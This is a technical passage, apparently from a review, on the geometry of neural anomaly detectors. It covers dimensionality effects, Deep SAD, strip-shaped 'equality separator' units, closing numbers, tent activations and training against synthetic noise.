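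For smoother problems, Bengio and colleagues repeat the classical result that an estimator that averages over nearby examples needs on the order of $n_1^{(4+d)/5}$ examples in $d$ dimensions to match the error that $n_1$ examples give in one dimension. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, six dimensions require about 10,000 and 21 dimensions about ten billion. But if the data lie on a smooth surface inside the larger space, $d$ is the dimension of that surface. Data with 21 columns that lie on a six-dimensional surface would therefore require about 10,000 examples.

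The paper leaves open whether all local methods suffer in this way. It conjectures that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of balls needed to cover the region, when the boundary must be simple within each ball. The number of balls may grow exponentially with the dimension of the surface. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), by the same researchers, attributes the problem "more precisely to the variability of the target".

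For anomaly detection, variability is a more useful guide than the number of dimensions. If normal data form one round cluster, a single Gaussian can enclose them in any number of dimensions. Parity is close to a worst case because every example's nearest neighbours belong to the other class, and there is little reason to expect this pattern in normal traffic or healthy patients. The results predict that local classifiers will underfit when the normal region is long, winding or broken into many pieces and there are too few training examples to cover it.

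### Uninformative dimensions

Even a perfect fit to the normal data doesn't ensure that a detector rejects anomalies well. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) examines how well a detector that knows the exact density of normal data performs as the number of dimensions grows. Each normal input consists of $d$ independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Anomalies follow the same distribution, except that the first number is larger by $\Delta$. The other $d-1$ numbers don't help distinguish anomalies from normal inputs.

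The detector rejects inputs of low density, which here means a large squared distance from 0. Let the threshold be $d + y\sqrt{2d}$. For large $d$, the squared distance of normal data approximately follows a bell curve with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The false positive rate is therefore $1-\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $y$. For anomalies, the mean is $d+\Delta^2$ and the variance is $2d+4\Delta^2$. The true positive rate, which is another name for recall, is then

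$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d}-\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d+4\Delta^2}}\right) \;\approx\; 1-\Phi\!\left(y-\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\right)$$

The difference between the two rates is roughly the height of the bell curve at $y$ times the shift:

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\approx\; \frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

This shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. As the number of uninformative dimensions grows, the detector's true positive rate approaches its false positive rate, which is the performance of random guessing. The table shows results for anomalies four standard deviations away, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

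| Dimensions | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

A single RBF unit centred at 0 ranks inputs by this distance, so the table applies to it at any width. A better choice of $s$ can make the unit easier to train but can't improve the ranking.

Extra dimensions help if they are informative. Suppose anomalies differ from normal data by half a standard deviation in every number. At the same false alarm rate, the detector catches only 8% of them with one number, but more than 99.9% with 1,024 numbers, where $\Delta^2$ is 256. High dimension hurts when the anomaly affects few of the numbers, such as a single field in a network connection.

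Reiss and colleagues illustrated the harmful case with a diabetes dataset of eight measurements, treating healthy patients as normal. They scored each patient by distance to the nearest healthy patients in the training set. Performance improved as they added the four most relevant measurements and declined with each of the remaining four. However, ordering the measurements by relevance requires some knowledge of the anomalies.

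They also tested features from large pretrained image networks. In one experiment, photographs of faces with one expression were normal and those with any other were anomalous. Distances in the features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, gave an AUROC of 0.600. A linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled anomalies reached 0.892. The features contained the expression, but the distance also counted everything else about the face. The linear classifier could ignore the rest because it was trained on the kinds of anomaly it was tested on. A classifier trained on only some kinds of anomaly could ignore features that matter for the others.

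*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives another explanation of why distances become uninformative. If 50,000 points are spread evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube of side 1, a smaller cube that holds ten of them on average must have a side of 0.9958, so a point's "neighbourhood" spans almost the full width of the large cube in every dimension. Real features aren't spread evenly, so this too is an extreme case.

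### Measuring distance in learned features

One remedy is to measure distance using learned features in which useful differences are large and other differences are small. Ghosal and colleagues trained image classifiers to score each class using only the features that contributed most to that score for the given image. They then rejected test images far from their nearest neighbours among the training images. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, the detector accepted 47.2% of them with ordinary training and 31.3% with the new method. The method did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for ordinary training.

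Their theoretical explanation is weaker than this result because they prove only a lower limit on how well the nearest-neighbour distance separates dense from sparse regions. The limit gets worse as the number of features rises, but that doesn't prove the separation itself does. They also found that an intermediate number of features worked best, since too few lose the information needed to tell unfamiliar images apart.

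Deep SAD, from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, learns the features for the purpose of anomaly detection. A network $\phi$ with weights $W$ turns each input into features, and a fixed point $c$ serves as the centre for normal data. With $n$ unlabelled examples $x_i$ and $m$ labelled examples $\tilde{x}_j$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\rVert^2\right)^{\tilde{y}_j} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2$$

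The first term pulls unlabelled examples, which the method assumes are mostly normal, towards the centre. The second term does the same for labelled normal examples, which have $\tilde{y}_j=1$ and contribute their squared distance from the centre. A labelled anomaly has $\tilde{y}_j=-1$ and contributes the inverse of its squared distance, which is 100 at a distance of 0.1, 1 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 10. This pushes anomalies away from the centre but doesn't require them to gather anywhere. The constant $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled examples. The last term, weight decay, discourages large weights by adding up the squared weights of all $L$ layers.

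After training, Deep SAD's anomaly score is the distance $\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert$. A Gaussian RBF unit on top of the features would rank inputs identically, and Lau, Seck and colleagues compare Deep SAD to a network whose output is such a unit. Deep SAD's developers tried other penalties for anomalies. Subtracting the squared distance leaves the loss with no lower limit, and it made training diverge. A hinge loss was difficult to optimise and performed worse.

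The experiment compared Deep SAD with methods that apply a Gaussian kernel directly to pixels, and with an ordinary two-class network. One of ten image classes was normal, and the other nine were anomalies. The labelled training anomalies came from only one of those nine classes, but the test included all nine. The table gives the average AUROC when 5% of the training data were labelled anomalies, except for the one-class SVM, which used no labelled anomalies.

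| Dataset | Numbers per image | One-class SVM | SSAD | Deep SAD | Two-class network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.928 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.620 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 0.635 |

Learned features helped most on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs vary in many ways unrelated to their class. On the other two datasets, the one-class SVM did well with 784 pixels, which supports the idea that the number of columns alone doesn't determine performance. Its scores somewhat overstate its performance, though, because the researchers chose its settings, and those of SSAD, by performance on a tenth of the test set. The scores also pool the seen anomaly with eight unseen ones.

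The same researchers also tested six smaller non-image datasets. SSAD with a Gaussian kernel beat Deep SAD on four of them, including one with 274 measurements per patient, where it scored 0.867 against 0.759. In the image experiments, they varied Deep SAD's output features from 16 to 512, and detection improved with more features before levelling off. Extra dimensions are apparently harmless, or even useful, when they are learned for the task.

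### Output layers with one centre per class

A classifier with several known classes can have one centre for each. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, used an output layer that computes the squared distance $\phi_k(x) = \lVert f(x)-W_k\rVert^2$ between the features $f(x)$ and a trained centre $W_k$. The nearest centre determines the predicted class, and the probability that the input belongs to none of the classes is

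$$\prod_k \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda-\phi_k(x)}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. With $\lambda=5$, an input exactly at one centre and far from the rest has a rejection probability of 0.7%. If it is far from all of them, the probability approaches 1. DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, also scores inputs by their distance from class centres in learned features.

The training loss penalises squared distance from the correct centre and closeness to the others. It uses the distances rather than the Gaussian outputs, so a distant example still produces a strong gradient. Even so, Burruss and colleagues found RBF units hard to train. To address this, they placed the RBF layer directly after the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, without the usual fully connected layers in between.

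In one test, the RBF network steered a small model car by camera along a track with black lines laid across it to mislead the network. The car stopped whenever the rejection probability passed 0.6. In 12 runs it left its lane twice, stopped safely seven times and completed the track three times. With an ordinary network it left the lane eight times and finished four times. The ordinary network couldn't stop the car, so the comparison mainly shows that the rejection signal was useful and doesn't show that the RBF network steered better.

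### When the features collapse

Features that bring normal data together may also bring anomalies with them. In the extreme case, the network maps every input, including every anomaly, to the centre $c$, and the first term of the Deep SAD objective reaches its minimum of zero. This can happen when the weights are zero and the final bias is $c$. Deep SAD therefore uses no bias terms or bounded activation functions, and fixes the centre before training. Enough labelled anomalies also prevent a complete collapse, because the penalty for an anomaly at the centre is infinite.

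Labelled anomalies don't prevent a partial collapse, as a small example shows. Suppose each connection has two numbers, the connection rate $x_1$ and the number of failed logins $x_2$, which are independent and standard normal for normal traffic. Seen attacks all have $x_1=4$ and the same distribution of $x_2$ as normal traffic. The network can only rescale the numbers, so its features are $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$, and the centre is at 0. If normal data and seen attacks have equal weight and there is no weight decay, training minimises

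$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{16w_1^2 + w_2^2x_2^2}\right]$$

The minimum is at $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=0$. From there, raising $w_2^2$ by a tiny amount would increase the loss on normal data by that amount and reduce the loss on attacks by only a sixteenth as much. The network therefore discards the failed logins, although the data contains no evidence that they are useless for other attacks.

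An intruder with an average connection rate is then at distance 0 from the centre, no matter how many logins failed, so it gets the most normal score possible. A ball around the centre in feature space corresponds to an infinitely long strip in the input space.

Deep SAD starts from a network trained to reproduce its inputs, so its features at first keep much of the input information, but its objective has no term to preserve it during later training. A partial collapse of the features could explain why Deep SAD missed most boots when trained with shirts in Ye and colleagues' experiments, though they did not check the features for collapse.

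Developers could require the features to preserve distances to some degree, so that for some constant $\ell>0$ and all pairs of inputs

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \ge \ell\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If some input maps to the centre, all inputs accepted by a ball of radius $R$ in feature space then lie within $R/\ell$ of that input, so the accepted region can't be an endless strip. But the features must also keep some of the variation in every uninformative dimension, and the larger $\ell$ is, the more of that noise the distance includes.

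## Counting the units needed to enclose the normal data

A half-space extends forever on one side, and a ball is hard to fit when inputs have many dimensions. A strip around a hyperplane is a compromise: it is bounded in one direction but not in the others, so several strips have to cross to enclose a region. Lau, Seck and colleagues proposed counting how many units of each kind are needed to enclose the normal data.

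### Equality separators

An equality separator computes the same weighted sum as a half-space classifier but accepts inputs for which it is close to zero:

$$|w\cdot x+b|\le\epsilon$$

The accepted points form a strip of width $2\epsilon/\lVert w\rVert$, centred on the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$. In the strict version, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the classifier accepts only points on the hyperplane.

A standard example is XOR, the function of two bits that is true when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). But the line $x_1+x_2=1$ passes through the first two points and misses the others, so one equality separator computes XOR.

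The full definition also includes classifiers that accept everything outside the strip. Including them nearly doubles the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that classifiers of one type can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is $2n+1$ for strict equality separators in $n$ dimensions and $n+1$ for half-spaces. In anomaly detection, the normal data belong inside the strip, so only classifiers that accept the inside are needed. Their VC dimension is $n+1$, and Lau, Seck and colleagues get the same bound on the error due to limited training data as for half-spaces.

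Gradient descent cannot train a rule that jumps from accepting to rejecting, so a network uses a smooth version, the bump activation:

$$B(z)=\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right],\qquad z=w\cdot x+b$$

With $\mu=0$, the output is 1 on the hyperplane and above 0.5 within about $1.18\,\sigma/\lVert w\rVert$ of it. The formula looks like the Gaussian RBF unit's, but it depends on the distance from a hyperplane instead of from a point.

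This makes a large difference in high dimensions. Suppose again that each normal input consists of independent standard normal numbers, and let $w$ have length 1 and $b=0$. The bump unit ignores every direction except that of $w$, so $z$ is standard normal in any number of dimensions. With $\sigma=1$, the unit therefore outputs 0.71 ± 0.28 for normal data in both 2 and 1,024 dimensions, while an RBF unit of the same width outputs practically zero in 1,024 dimensions.

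Its gradient still vanishes far from the hyperplane, so a unit that starts in a poor position can remain untrained. Lau, Seck and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 10 in hidden layers to reduce this risk, but their results still varied between runs.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The bump unit long predates its use in anomaly detection. According to Lau, Seck and colleagues, Gary Flake introduced two forms of it in his 1993 doctoral thesis, both for ordinary two-class problems. His hyper-ridge classifier computes the sign of $1-(w\cdot x+b)^2$, which is positive inside a strip. His hyper-hill network replaces the sign with a Gaussian curve so that gradient descent can train it.

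Scheirer and colleagues developed the strip while working on open set recognition. Their one-vs-set machine starts from a trained linear SVM and adds a second hyperplane on the far side of the normal data. An optimisation then moves both hyperplanes in or out to balance training errors against open space risk.

Lau, Seck and colleagues regard the one-vs-set machine, the hyper-ridge and the hyper-hill as the same classifier with different training procedures. The one-vs-set machine trains an SVM and then fits its strip, a procedure they consider too inflexible to build into a neural network. A bump unit can learn its strip together with the rest of the network.

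A single strip does little to reduce open space risk in high dimensions. In the earlier example, the normal data lie in a ball inside another ball twice as wide. A strip just wide enough to contain the inner ball has an open space risk of 0.59 in two dimensions, compared with 0.75 for the half-space, but in ten dimensions its risk is no lower than the half-space's.

### The closing number

The closing number of a type of classifier is the smallest number of them whose accepted regions can intersect in a closed region. If $A_i$ is the region that classifier $h_i$ accepts and $H$ contains all classifiers of the type, it is

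$$\mathrm{CN}(H)=\min\{k:\ \text{some } h_1,\dots,h_k\in H \text{ have } 0<\mathrm{vol}(A_1\cap\dots\cap A_k)<\infty\}$$

Lau, Seck and colleagues prove that in $n$ dimensions the closing number, the fewest units that can enclose the normal data, is 1 for RBF units, $n$ for equality separators and $n+1$ for half-spaces. In the plane, one RBF unit encloses a disc, two equality separators enclose the parallelogram where their strips cross, and three half-planes can enclose a triangle.

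One RBF unit is enough, because a ball has finite volume. In $n$ dimensions, $n$ equality separators are enough, because the strips $|x_1|\le1,\dots,|x_n|\le1$ intersect in a cube of volume $2^n$.

Fewer than $n$ units can never enclose a region. With $k<n$ weight vectors, there is a direction $v$ perpendicular to all of them. Moving along $v$ changes none of the sums $w_i\cdot x$, so every accepted point stays in the region. Cutting the region into slices of equal thickness along $v$ therefore gives infinitely many slices of equal volume, so the total volume is either zero or infinite.

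For half-spaces, $n+1$ are enough, since the conditions $x_1\ge0,\dots,x_n\ge0$ and $x_1+\dots+x_n\le1$ enclose a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in $n$ dimensions. To see that $n$ are too few, write them as $w_i\cdot x\le b_i$. If the weight vectors are linearly dependent, some direction is perpendicular to all of them and the previous argument applies. Otherwise the $n$ hyperplanes meet in a single point $c$. Doubling the distance of an accepted point from $c$ gives

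$$w_i\cdot\big(c+2(x-c)\big)=b_i+2\,(w_i\cdot x-b_i)\le b_i$$

so the new point satisfies every condition too. The region is a cone with its tip at $c$. Doubling it leaves it unchanged but multiplies its volume by $2^n$, so again the volume must be zero or infinite. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, give essentially this argument and call the fact well known.

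Using $n$ strips instead of $n+1$ half-spaces does not reduce the number of parameters. Both shapes have one direction, but a strip has two edges and a half-space has one. Counting directions and edges, $n$ strips and $n+1$ half-spaces both have $n(n+1)$ adjustable quantities.

### How often the units enclose a region

The closing number is the minimum number of units that can enclose a region. A second part of the theorem concerns how many choices of weights achieve this minimum. For equality separators, almost all choices do, because $n$ randomly chosen weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, and the strips then intersect in a parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides. Half-spaces need $n+1$ weight vectors that point outwards all around the region.

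Lau, Seck and colleagues do not calculate how rare that is. A theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 makes the calculation possible. Suppose $N$ half-spaces all contain a common point in their interiors. Suppose also that their weight vectors are independent, each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and any $n$ of them are linearly independent. The probability that the half-spaces enclose a bounded region then equals the chance of getting at least $n$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin:

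$$\Pr(\text{closed})=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=n}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For $N=n+1$, all $n$ tosses have to be heads, which has probability $2^{-n}$. This also follows directly from the fact that any $n+1$ such vectors satisfy one equation $c_1w_1+\dots+c_{n+1}w_{n+1}=0$, unique up to scale, and the region is closed exactly when all the coefficients have the same sign. Each vector is equally likely to point the opposite way, so all $2^{n+1}$ sign patterns are equally likely. In two of them all the signs are the same, so the probability is $2/2^{n+1}=2^{-n}$.

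The table applies this calculation to the input sizes of the three datasets and to the plane.

| Numbers per input, $n$ | $n+1$ half-spaces | $2n$ half-spaces | $3n$ half-spaces | $n$ strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 21 (Thyroid) | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 119 (NSL-KDD) | $10^{-36}$ | 0.5 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 (MVTec) | $10^{-308}$ | 0.5 | almost 1 | 1 |

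At the closing number, strips have an overwhelming advantage over half-spaces. Much of it comes from each strip having two edges, which makes $n$ strips equivalent to $2n$ half-spaces in opposite pairs. Without the pairing, $2n$ random half-spaces enclose a region half the time, and $3n$ are very unlikely to fail in high dimensions. Lau, Seck and colleagues write that there is no reason to expect closed regions from $n+1$ "or more" half-spaces. Closure is indeed not guaranteed, but for random weights a moderately wider layer would be enough to make it likely.

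Trained weights are not random, however. Suppose all the seen attacks have a high connection rate. Every half-space that cuts them off may then have a weight vector pointing towards higher rates, so the normal region extends forever towards low rates, no matter how many half-spaces there are. A strip trained on the same attacks has a second edge, which also rejects very low rates.

### Closed regions can still be huge

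Strips that training has aligned with the seen anomalies can enclose a region, but one too long to fit tightly around the normal data. Take two strips in the plane that each extend 1 unit either side of the origin. If they cross at a right angle, they enclose a square whose corners are 1.4 units from the centre. If they cross at an angle of 1°, they enclose a parallelogram whose farthest corners are 115 units from the centre and whose area is 57 times as large.

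More generally, if the rows of the matrix $W$ are the weight vectors and strip $i$ accepts $|w_i\cdot x+b_i|\le\epsilon_i$, then

$$\text{enclosed volume}=\frac{2^n\,\epsilon_1\cdots\epsilon_n}{|\det W|}$$

The determinant is zero when the vectors are linearly dependent. As they approach linear dependence, the region stays closed but its volume grows without limit. Lau, Seck and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the closing number concerns only whether the volume is finite and is not explicitly connected to making it small.

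Even a perfect arrangement of units encloses some space outside the normal data, and anomalies in that space are accepted. Suppose the normal data fill a ball of radius 1. The table gives the smallest region that each type can form around the ball with its closing number of units.

| Shape | Units | Volume in 2 dimensions | Volume in 10 dimensions | Share filled by normal data in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
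| Ball | 1 RBF unit | 3.14 | 2.55 | 100% |
| Cube | $n$ strips | 4 | 1,024 | 0.25% |
| Regular simplex | $n+1$ half-spaces | 5.20 | about 14,700 | 0.017% |

The strips do better than the half-spaces, but in ten dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume is in its corners, far from any normal data. More strips in other directions would trim the corners. The closing number is therefore the minimum needed to avoid an infinite region, and a good fit may require many more units.

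### Networks add their units up

The theorem is about intersections, where an input must satisfy every unit. A network instead forms a weighted sum of its units' outputs and compares it with a threshold. With two bump units and weights of 1, the output layer accepts $x$ when

$$h_1(x)+h_2(x)>t$$

If $t=1.5$, both outputs must exceed 0.5 because neither can be more than 1, so the accepted region lies inside the parallelogram where the strips cross. If $t=0.5$, one large output is enough, so the network accepts both strips along their entire infinite length. For any number of bump units with positive weights and linearly independent directions, the region is closed only if the threshold exceeds the sum of all the weights except the smallest. Training on normal data and one kind of anomaly may not produce such a threshold.

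An open region made of strips is still less harmful than a half-space. Within a ball of radius $R$, a half-space through the centre covers half the volume for every $R$, whereas the share covered by a fixed number of strips shrinks in proportion to $1/R$. An unseen anomaly at a random distant point would therefore probably fall outside all the strips. Real anomalies are not placed at random, though, and one that differs from the normal data only in a direction parallel to the strips is accepted at any distance.

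ReLU units can also produce a closed region when the network adds them. If $n+1$ weight vectors point outwards all around the origin, then every input other than the origin activates at least one of the units, and the score

$$f(x)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x)$$

falls below zero far away in every direction. The function $1-|x|$ from the earlier example is the case $n=1$, with two units.

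So the counts are still achievable in networks, and the lower limits still apply. If the first hidden layer computes fewer than $n$ weighted sums, moving the input in some direction leaves all of them unchanged, and no later layer of any kind can make the region bounded. The requirement is stricter for monotonic units. Beise and colleagues prove that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, every connected piece of every class's region is unbounded, however many layers the network has. The theorem covers ReLU and every continuous, strictly increasing activation, such as the sigmoid.

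Their proof treats the two kinds of activation separately. With a strictly increasing activation, they first adjust the weights slightly so that the hidden layers map different inputs to different points. In the last hidden layer's space, each class occupies an intersection of fewer than $n+1$ half-spaces, which is unbounded. If a piece of the region in input space were bounded, its image would have an edge inside this intersection. Tracing that edge back to input space would lead to accepted points just outside the piece, which contradicts the assumption that the piece was complete.

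With ReLU, some unit may output zero for an accepted input. Lowering that unit's weighted sum further doesn't change the network's output, so the network accepts an endless path of inputs. If no unit outputs zero anywhere on the piece, the hidden layers are linear there, and the argument for half-spaces applies.

This result is independent of the closing-number paper, and it extends the $n+1$ requirement from intersections to real networks, as a necessary condition. A ReLU classifier on the 1,024 DINOv2 features needs at least one layer with 1,025 or more units to enclose anything in that feature space.

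A trained network that meets the condition may still have an open region. Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, studied networks of sigmoid units and found that the boundary can be closed when there are more hidden units than inputs. But they proved that deciding whether a given network's boundary is closed is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works for every network. They concluded that such networks are "definitely not adequate" where reliable rejection is required. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a worst case, since particular networks may be easy to check. For example, checking $n$ bump units combined as above only requires computing a determinant and comparing the threshold with the weights.

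### Closed in which space?

Lau, Seck and colleagues suggest applying closing numbers layer by layer, to choose how many units each layer needs to enclose a region in the space of the layer before it. As in the Deep SAD example, a region can be closed in that space but open in the input space. A ReLU can cause this too. Suppose the first layer computes the single feature $\max(0,x)$, and an RBF unit accepts feature values near 0. Every negative input has the feature value 0, so the classifier accepts all of them, even though one unit is enough to close the region in feature space, as its closing number implies.

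Bendale and Boult prove a theorem that seems to rule this out for linear features. They consider a linear map $T$ from $n$ input dimensions to $m$ features. If the classifier has low open space risk in feature space, they say, it also has a bounded risk in the input space. For the case where $T$ discards dimensions, they use the fact that the open space lies inside a ball of radius $r_o$. Each discarded dimension can then extend over a length of at most $2r_o$, so

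$$\text{accepted open volume among inputs}\;\le\;(2r_o)^{\,n-m}\times\text{accepted open volume among features}$$

If the volume on the right is zero, the volume on the left is too. Otherwise the bound can grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions; with $r_o=10$, each one multiplies it by 20. Without the outer ball there would be no bound, because a region that is closed in feature space becomes an infinite cylinder in input space.

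The theorem is weaker still because of how it defines open space. Bendale and Boult define the open part of the feature space as the image of the open part of the input space. Suppose $T$ discards the number of failed logins. A connection with an ordinary rate and a thousand failed logins belongs to open space, but $T$ maps it to the same point as a normal connection. To have zero risk in feature space, a detector would have to reject that point, and therefore the normal connection too. When $T$ discards dimensions, it is therefore almost impossible for a useful detector to meet the condition for the guarantee.

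Closure carries over from the feature space to the input space if inputs far from the data always have features far from the data's features. The distance-preserving condition described for Deep SAD ensures this. A layer that computes $n$ linearly independent weighted sums also ensures it, before the activation is applied. Activations that flatten out, including the ReLU and the bump, can break this property.

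### When the inputs are bounded

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the set of valid images and every part of it have finite volume. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) use this in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* to argue that deep networks generally have bounded open space risk. If every input lies in a fixed range and the network combines finitely many bounded functions, every feature also lies in a fixed range. A classifier that rejects features outside that range accepts only a bounded region. They add that overlap between the features of different classes may be at least as serious a problem as features far from the data.

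The closing number loses its meaning on bounded inputs, because even a single half-space can accept a positive, finite volume, as does a classifier that accepts everything. The accepted region can still be large. A half-space whose boundary passes through the centre of the cube of valid images accepts half of all possible images, most of which look like random noise.

Even when inputs are limited to a permitted range, the theorem of Beise and colleagues implies that in a narrow network, a continuous region of accepted inputs connects every accepted input to the edge of that range. How serious this is depends on the data. Ordinary photographs often contain completely black or white pixels, so some normal images are already at the edge. For a quantity like the number of bytes in a connection, the edge may be many times further out than any normal example, or there may be no natural limit.

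For bounded inputs, it makes more sense to measure how much of the permitted range away from the data a classifier accepts. Strips can still help, since each one restricts a direction on both sides, but the number of units does not measure how much they help.

### Tents and repeated strips

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, replaced the Gaussian bump with two straight lines:

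$$f(z)=\max(0,\,\delta-|z|)$$

The output is $\delta$ at $z=0$ and falls to zero at a distance of $\delta$ on either side. Training adjusts $\delta$ along with the weights. Inside the tent the slope is 1 or −1, so the gradient doesn't fade as it does for a Gaussian. Outside the tent the slope is zero, so a unit whose inputs all start there cannot learn. To prevent this, the researchers initialized $\delta$ to 1 and used batch normalization, which rescales the weighted sums to a standard range during training.

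Rozsa and Boult prove that an increasing activation such as ReLU has unbounded open space risk and that a tent has bounded risk. Their proof treats each unit as a classifier of its weighted sum $z$, a single number. In the original input space, however, a tent is active on a strip, so the closing number of tents is $n$, the same as for equality separators. They also concede that finite weights and inputs bound the risk of any network in practice, but argue that tents make it much smaller.

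Their experiments tested resistance to adversarial images rather than rejection of anomalies. The baseline was adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Weight decay on $\delta$ made the tents narrower. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits that each network classified correctly.

| Test | Adversarial training | Tents with decay of 0.12 | Tents without decay |
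|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| One gradient step, computed on the network itself | 96.1 | 87.6 | 68.1 |
| One gradient step, computed on another network | 97.9 | 73.9 | 70.2 |
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 91.5 | 88.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepFool | 2.1 | 92.9 | 11.8 |
| Average of six attacks on the network itself | 76.8 | 91.8 | 30.6 |

Without decay, PGD fooled the network on almost every digit, so the tent shape alone gave little protection. Narrow tents have the best average across all six attacks, but their lead comes entirely from DeepFool. Over the other five attacks, adversarial training averages 91.8 and narrow tents average 91.6.

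The narrow tents may also be less robust than they look. Images altered to mislead a different network did more damage than images altered with full knowledge of the tent network, although an attacker with full knowledge could have used either. DeepFool could change a digit by any amount, so it should nearly always have been able to succeed. Both results suggest that the attacks failed partly because a tent's gradient is zero outside its strip, which left them without a direction to follow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a smaller open space risk made the network more robust.

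Another variant keeps a single weighted sum but accepts several separate intervals of it, which gives a set of parallel strips. Lau, Pan and colleagues show in *Geometric Implications of Classification on Reducing Open Space Risk* that adding intervals can raise the VC dimension of such classifiers without limit, while their open space risk stays below that of half-spaces. The VC dimension grows because $k$ intervals on a line can pick out any subset of $2k$ points. A classifier that can fit the training data more flexibly therefore need not accept more of the space far from that data. But parallel strips all leave the same directions unrestricted, so enclosing a region still takes $n$ of these classifiers, with linearly independent weight vectors.

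## Training against synthetic and borrowed anomalies

Strips and balls limit the normal region through the shape of the units. A developer can instead keep an ordinary network and add artificial points from the rest of the input space to its training data, labelled as anomalous. These synthetic anomalies are often random noise and aren't meant to resemble real attacks or diseases.

### Normal data against uniform noise

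People used this trick as a rule of thumb for years before anyone worked out what the resulting classifier learns. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that it learns a density level set. Let $\mu(x)$ be the density of the artificial points, and give normal data a share $s$ of the total weight. The calculation is the same as for seen anomalies, so the best classifier accepts $x$ when

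$$\frac{p(x)}{\mu(x)} > \rho,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

If the artificial points are uniform, $\mu$ is constant and this is a threshold on $p$ alone. The developer sets the threshold through the weight $s$.

If normal data follow a standard bell curve and noise is spread evenly between −10 and 10, the noise has a density of 0.05. With equal weights, the classifier accepts values where $p$ exceeds 0.05. These lie between −2.04 and 2.04 and include 96% of normal data. To narrow the interval to between −1.96 and 1.96, which holds 95%, the developer sets $\rho$ to 1.17 and gives normal data 46% of the weight.

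About a fifth of the noise lands inside the accepted interval and is labelled anomalous although it looks normal. These labels do no harm and set the threshold, since the classifier accepts a point only where normal data outweighs the noise.

The result also gave researchers a way to score detectors without labelled anomalies. The natural measure of error is the volume on which the accepted region and the true level set disagree, but nobody can compute it because the level set is unknown. The classification risk needs only a test set of normal data and more noise:

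$$R(f)=\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,\big(\text{share of normal data rejected}\big)+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\big(\text{share of noise accepted}\big)$$

Steinwart and colleagues proved that a sequence of classifiers approaches the level set exactly when its risk approaches the minimum, $R^*$. If the density ratio is rarely close to $\rho$, they can also say how fast:

$$\text{volume of disagreement}\;\le\; c\,\big(R(f)-R^*\big)^{r/(1+r)}$$

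Here $r$ is the noise exponent, which is large when few points lie near the threshold. With $r=1$, reducing the excess risk to a hundredth reduces the bound on the disagreement to a tenth. (Lau, Zhou and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round.)

They then built an SVM using this approach and proved that its risk converges to the minimum as the data grow, given a Gaussian kernel, as many noise points as real ones, and a complexity penalty that shrinks suitably. The proof does not show how fast the risk converges.

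They tested their SVM on artificial data with ten numbers per input and on one computer's outgoing traffic, recorded over 16 months and summarised as 12 numbers per hour. On the traffic data, they trained with 4,000 normal hours and 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random. Their SVM and a mixture of bell curves did about equally well, and both had a much lower risk than the one-class SVM at nearly every level. On the artificial data, which were close to bell-shaped, methods that fitted bell curves did best and their SVM usually came next.

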